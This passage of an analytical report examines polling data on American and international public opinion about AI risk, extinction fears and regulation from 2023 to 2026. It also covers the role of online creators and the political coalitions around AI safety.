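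The Nation's coverage changed too. Transformer had earlier quoted the magazine's claim that AI "knows" things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Futrelle's article treats AI agents as a serious danger. The two articles don't show that any one person changed their mind, since a magazine can publish writers who disagree.

Several prominent critics did not change their positions. Becker told listeners in October not to take the "AI doom narrative" seriously. In November Pinker still rejected the predictions of doom. In late October Hedges and the historian Jill Lepore discussed the summer's attack but concentrated on the people who own the technology. Lepore thought companies should not be allowed to run the technology without public oversight.

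Around the end of November, Gebru told CNN that discussion of AI too often turned to hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between countries, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. That month American senators had warned that AI could develop faster than governments and businesses could protect banks, hospitals and energy systems. Those are present-day targets, and the summer's attacks had made the concern more credible. Gebru objected that treating AI mainly as a national security issue could remove decisions about it from public debate.

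## 2023 to 2026: audiences and public opinion

View counts show that many people saw Coxon's thread and Spartz's videos, but not who they were or whether they believed what they saw. Polls on news habits show how much people rely on creators, and polls on AI show how opinion changed while safety advocates and skeptics were building their audiences.

### How many people get news from creators

In June 2026, 58 percent of American adults said social media was an important way to keep up with the news, up from 43 percent in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026). The figure was 76 percent for adults under 30 and 41 percent for those 65 or over.

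Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* reports that 21 percent of Americans regularly got news from "news influencers" in August 2025, the same share as a year earlier. The share was 38 percent among adults under 30 and 8 percent among those 65 or over. Pew defined news influencers as people with many followers who often post about news, politics or social issues. This definition fits Ed Zitron better than Hank Green, so the figure probably misses part of the audience for videos about AI.

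Sixty-nine percent of these people said they mostly happen to come across creators' news rather than look for it, which helps explain why Spartz's choice of title mattered so much. Fifty-two percent of those aged 50 or over said a major reason they get news from influencers was that the influencers shared their opinions or values, compared with 35 percent of those under 50.

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, asks a similar question in 48 countries and territories. It asks whether people consumed news in the last week from creators or influencers "who mainly focus on news" (wording reproduced in Egan's *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?*). Twenty-seven percent did, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026). The share rises to 46 percent when creators of every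 type are included, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The higher figure is more relevant here, because comedians and science presenters have done much of the arguing about AI.

People in some countries depend on creators for news much more than people in others. A third of respondents in Kenya said creators met all or most of their news needs, though the African samples overrepresented young, urban people. The figure was 26 percent in Thailand, 23 percent in Peru and 15 percent in the United States. Just 3 percent of Americans got their news only from creators. An American who saw a warning about AI on YouTube had therefore probably also come across the subject elsewhere, which makes it hard to attribute a change of opinion to the video.

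Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* reports that 32 percent of Americans get news from podcasts at least sometimes. In August 2026, 34 percent regularly got news on YouTube, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age*. The same share get news from email newsletters often or sometimes, but 62 percent of newsletter readers usually don't read most of those they receive (Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*). Zitron says more than half of his subscribers open each issue, which would make them unusually attentive.

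### General worry about AI

Our World in Data points out that few polls repeat the same question about AI for years. Pew Research Center has one of the longest series. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figure includes independents who lean toward it.

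| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 (June) | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Almost all the increase in general worry about AI came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before safety groups began paying creators on any significant scale. Worry then barely changed while Zitron, Species and ControlAI were building their audiences. Either the creators had little effect on it, or the warnings and rebuttals roughly offset each other.

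Overall concern held steady, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. News influencers reach the two parties about equally, so the amount of news people get from them can't explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that a Republican president wants AI to develop quickly, though Democrats and Republicans may also follow different influencers.

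In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Pew found no similar dip in 2025. The two questions measure different things, since someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may think AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about it.

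The share of adults under 30 who said AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a single year, while their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent. Young adults get more news from creators than other age groups do, and many are looking for their first jobs. Gallup's figures can't be used to separate the effect of what they watched from the effect of what they expected at work.

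### Fear of extinction

The polling company YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" in a 2023 survey of 20,810 adults. It repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov reports the results from 2025.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
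|---|---|
| 2023, first poll | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Fear of extinction fell after the warnings of 2023, then rose again, though not to its earlier level. The forecast *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, between the last two polls, but only the timing links it to the increase. People may simply have become more pessimistic about AI in general, as the share of Americans who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 40 to 47 percent between March and June. The margin of error was about 4 points in June. If it was similar in March, the 6-point rise in fear of extinction is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

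By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had diverged on this question too. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Because the comparison starts in 2023, it doesn't show how much of the increase among liberals came after Coxon's resignation.

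Someone can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, in *NEW POLL*). Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not.

Jain describes these voters as not caring. Some may feel they can't do anything about it, or expect it to happen long after the next election. But people also give pollsters answers they have hardly thought about. A voter who has never considered the question can easily say "likely", whereas choosing two issues requires comparing the risk with prices and health care.

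That result fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer). But a concern's rank depends partly on what else is on the list. In Clearer Thinking's study of 16 worries about AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin. Seismic's finding is good evidence about the public's priorities, but it doesn't show that people reject the idea that AI could cause extinction.

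### Support for regulation

Far more people want AI regulated than fear that it will end humanity. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult U.S. citizens around the start of April whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or neither. Forty-eight percent said "much more" and 27 percent "somewhat more", while only 4 percent wanted less.

In March, 41 percent had told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. The table above omits this figure because the wording covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. If 75 percent want more regulation, then at least 34 percent want it without being concerned about extinction from any technology, though this is approximate because the two figures come from different samples. Even so, politicians who want to regulate AI don't need to persuade voters that it could kill everyone.

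Support for slowing AI down differed across three 2026 polls because some proposed more demanding measures than others, not because opinion changed. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, 55 percent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. That month, 48 percent supported a pause when the polling firm Public First, working for POLITICO, asked people to choose between a pause and continued work on more powerful systems.

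About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brought up *The Terminator* when talking about machines that kill people. He is only one respondent, but Hollywood had introduced most people to that idea long before YouTube existed.

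### Before and after September 2026

The clearest comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after the resignation. In August, 36 percent said the effect was negative. In a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent did, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September sample was 1,277 adults. If August's sample was a similar size, chance could produce a difference of nearly 4 points, so the polls don't show that opinion changed.

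Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet a thread with well over 100 million views and several days of television coverage produced, at most, a small increase in general pessimism within two weeks. Their effect on fear of extinction may have been larger, but the Reuters/Ipsos question didn't cover that.

Public First asked about extinction directly from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's thread. Among 2,064 American adults, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. *Poll* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet The Blaze, said that both sides of politics "have the same fear". Its figures show a moderate gap, with 61 percent of people on the right choosing one of the three answers, compared with 72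 percent on the left. Nearly all of the difference was in the "significant risk" category.

The 17 percent who expected near-certain destruction agree with the most pessimistic people in the field, such as MIRI's leaders, and rate the risk far higher than the typical AI researcher does. It is hard to believe that one American in six sincerely expects this, given how few voters had ranked AI among their main concerns in June. Some may have chosen the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI.

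Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, 55 to 65 percent of people saw at least a moderate risk, and an average of 12 percent thought destruction almost certain, the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Another 22 to 33 percent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. Fear of extinction is therefore not limited to American politics or English-speaking YouTube, though one round of polling can't show how much of it was new.

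YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents also wanted AI development to slow down, but a slowdown that bound only American companies would make it hard for the United States to stay ahead.

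### Do warnings and rebuttals change minds?

Polls can show that opinion changed but seldom why. Experiments are better at showing why, because researchers randomly choose who sees a message. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers slightly more worried about existential harm, while Severin Field's short texts had almost no effect. Both studies tested warnings rather than rebuttals such as an episode of Zitron's podcast, and neither followed people who listened to one creator for months.

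So neither these experiments nor the polls measure how much the skeptics influence their audiences. Comparing Zitron's subscribers with everyone else wouldn't measure it either, because people who already think AI is overhyped are more likely to subscribe.

In a useful study, researchers would recruit people who follow none of these shows and randomly assign them to a skeptical podcast, a safety podcast or one about something else. Participants would answer YouGov's extinction question before they started, after a month and again some months later. The later surveys matter because any effect may fade. Shapira has said that many people hear a discussion like his, agree with it and walk away, after which "it kind of dissipates".

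The study would also need separate questions about what AI can do, how fast it is improving, whether people can control it and why companies warn about it. A single question about "concern" would miss two effects Zitron might have on listeners. He might convince them that chatbots are unreliable without making them feel any safer, since unreliable software can be dangerous too. He might also make them more hostile to AI companies and so more willing to support regulation that safety advocates want.

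An experiment to test whether skeptical podcasts reduce concern about extinction would have to be large. If 43 percent of the comparison group were concerned, and a month of skeptical episodes reduced that to 38 percent among listeners, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If only half of those assigned to listen did so, the average effect would fall to 2.5 percentage points and each group would need about 6,000 people.

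YouTube comments are a poor substitute for such a study, because the few viewers who comment probably feel more strongly than the rest. Researchers could learn more by tracking whether the same commenters changed their views over time, but they would still learn nothing about most viewers, who don't comment.

To study recommendations, researchers could open new accounts, play either a skeptical video or a warning on each, and record what YouTube suggests next. This would show whether the site recommends more extreme videos on either side. To learn what real viewers click on, researchers would need volunteers to share their viewing histories.

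A network study could map which creators interview, quote or link to one another. It might show less separation than their quarrels suggest, since Shapira had Gary Marcus on his show and Green interviewed both Nate Soares and critics of AI hype. But it couldn't show whether viewers agree with any of them.

### Sanders, Bannon and the declaration

Creators' links to politics are easier to document than their effect on public opinion. Bernie Sanders's viral video with Jeffrey Ladish about superhuman AI came out some months before Sanders's bill and gave Ladish a larger audience than most advocates can reach. Green also interviewed Sanders.

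In September 2026 Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, according to The Blaze. The video shows that he was in contact with safety advocates before then, but not that Ladish persuaded him. He may have invited Ladish because he was already worried.

By April 2026 politicians and commentators who agree on little else had endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, told the Inquirer that they included Sanders, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies".

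Cumming said AI was the only issue on which these people were "fighting for the same thing". As a spokesman for one of the movement's main organisations, he had reason to emphasise how broad the support was. The Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. A union can sign to protect jobs, and someone like Bannon can sign because he distrusts technology companies. The declaration is good evidence that the signatories agree people should control AI and companies should answer for it, but much weaker evidence of how many expect extinction.

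In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. But voters in the two parties were moving apart even as leaders from both were joining forces. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. A poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September found a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

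Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, partly blames the divide over AI safety on spending by opposing camps. She told the Inquirer that policymakers now treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her explanation is plausible for politicians, who depend on donors, but it accounts less well for voters, since Pew found Republican concern falling from 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed.

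Some creators were trying to build the alliance themselves. Shapira interviewed Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper about their documentary *The AI Doc*, and titled one segment "Building a Coalition Against Superintelligence Development: From Bernie to Bannon". Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, said he wanted the film to reach people in places like Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas. Tremper had also helped start the Creators Coalition on AI with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the film director Daniel Kwan. The film's website asks viewers to get involved.

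The Future of Life Institute connects several of these efforts, since it pays for creators' videos and its spokesman promoted the declaration. But nobody has shown that Bannon, Beck or Nader signed because of something a creator made. Their support and the growth of safety channels may both have come from wider discontent with AI companies. The emails that Siliconversations' viewers sent to politicians are firmer evidence of political influence, because the video had asked viewers to send them.
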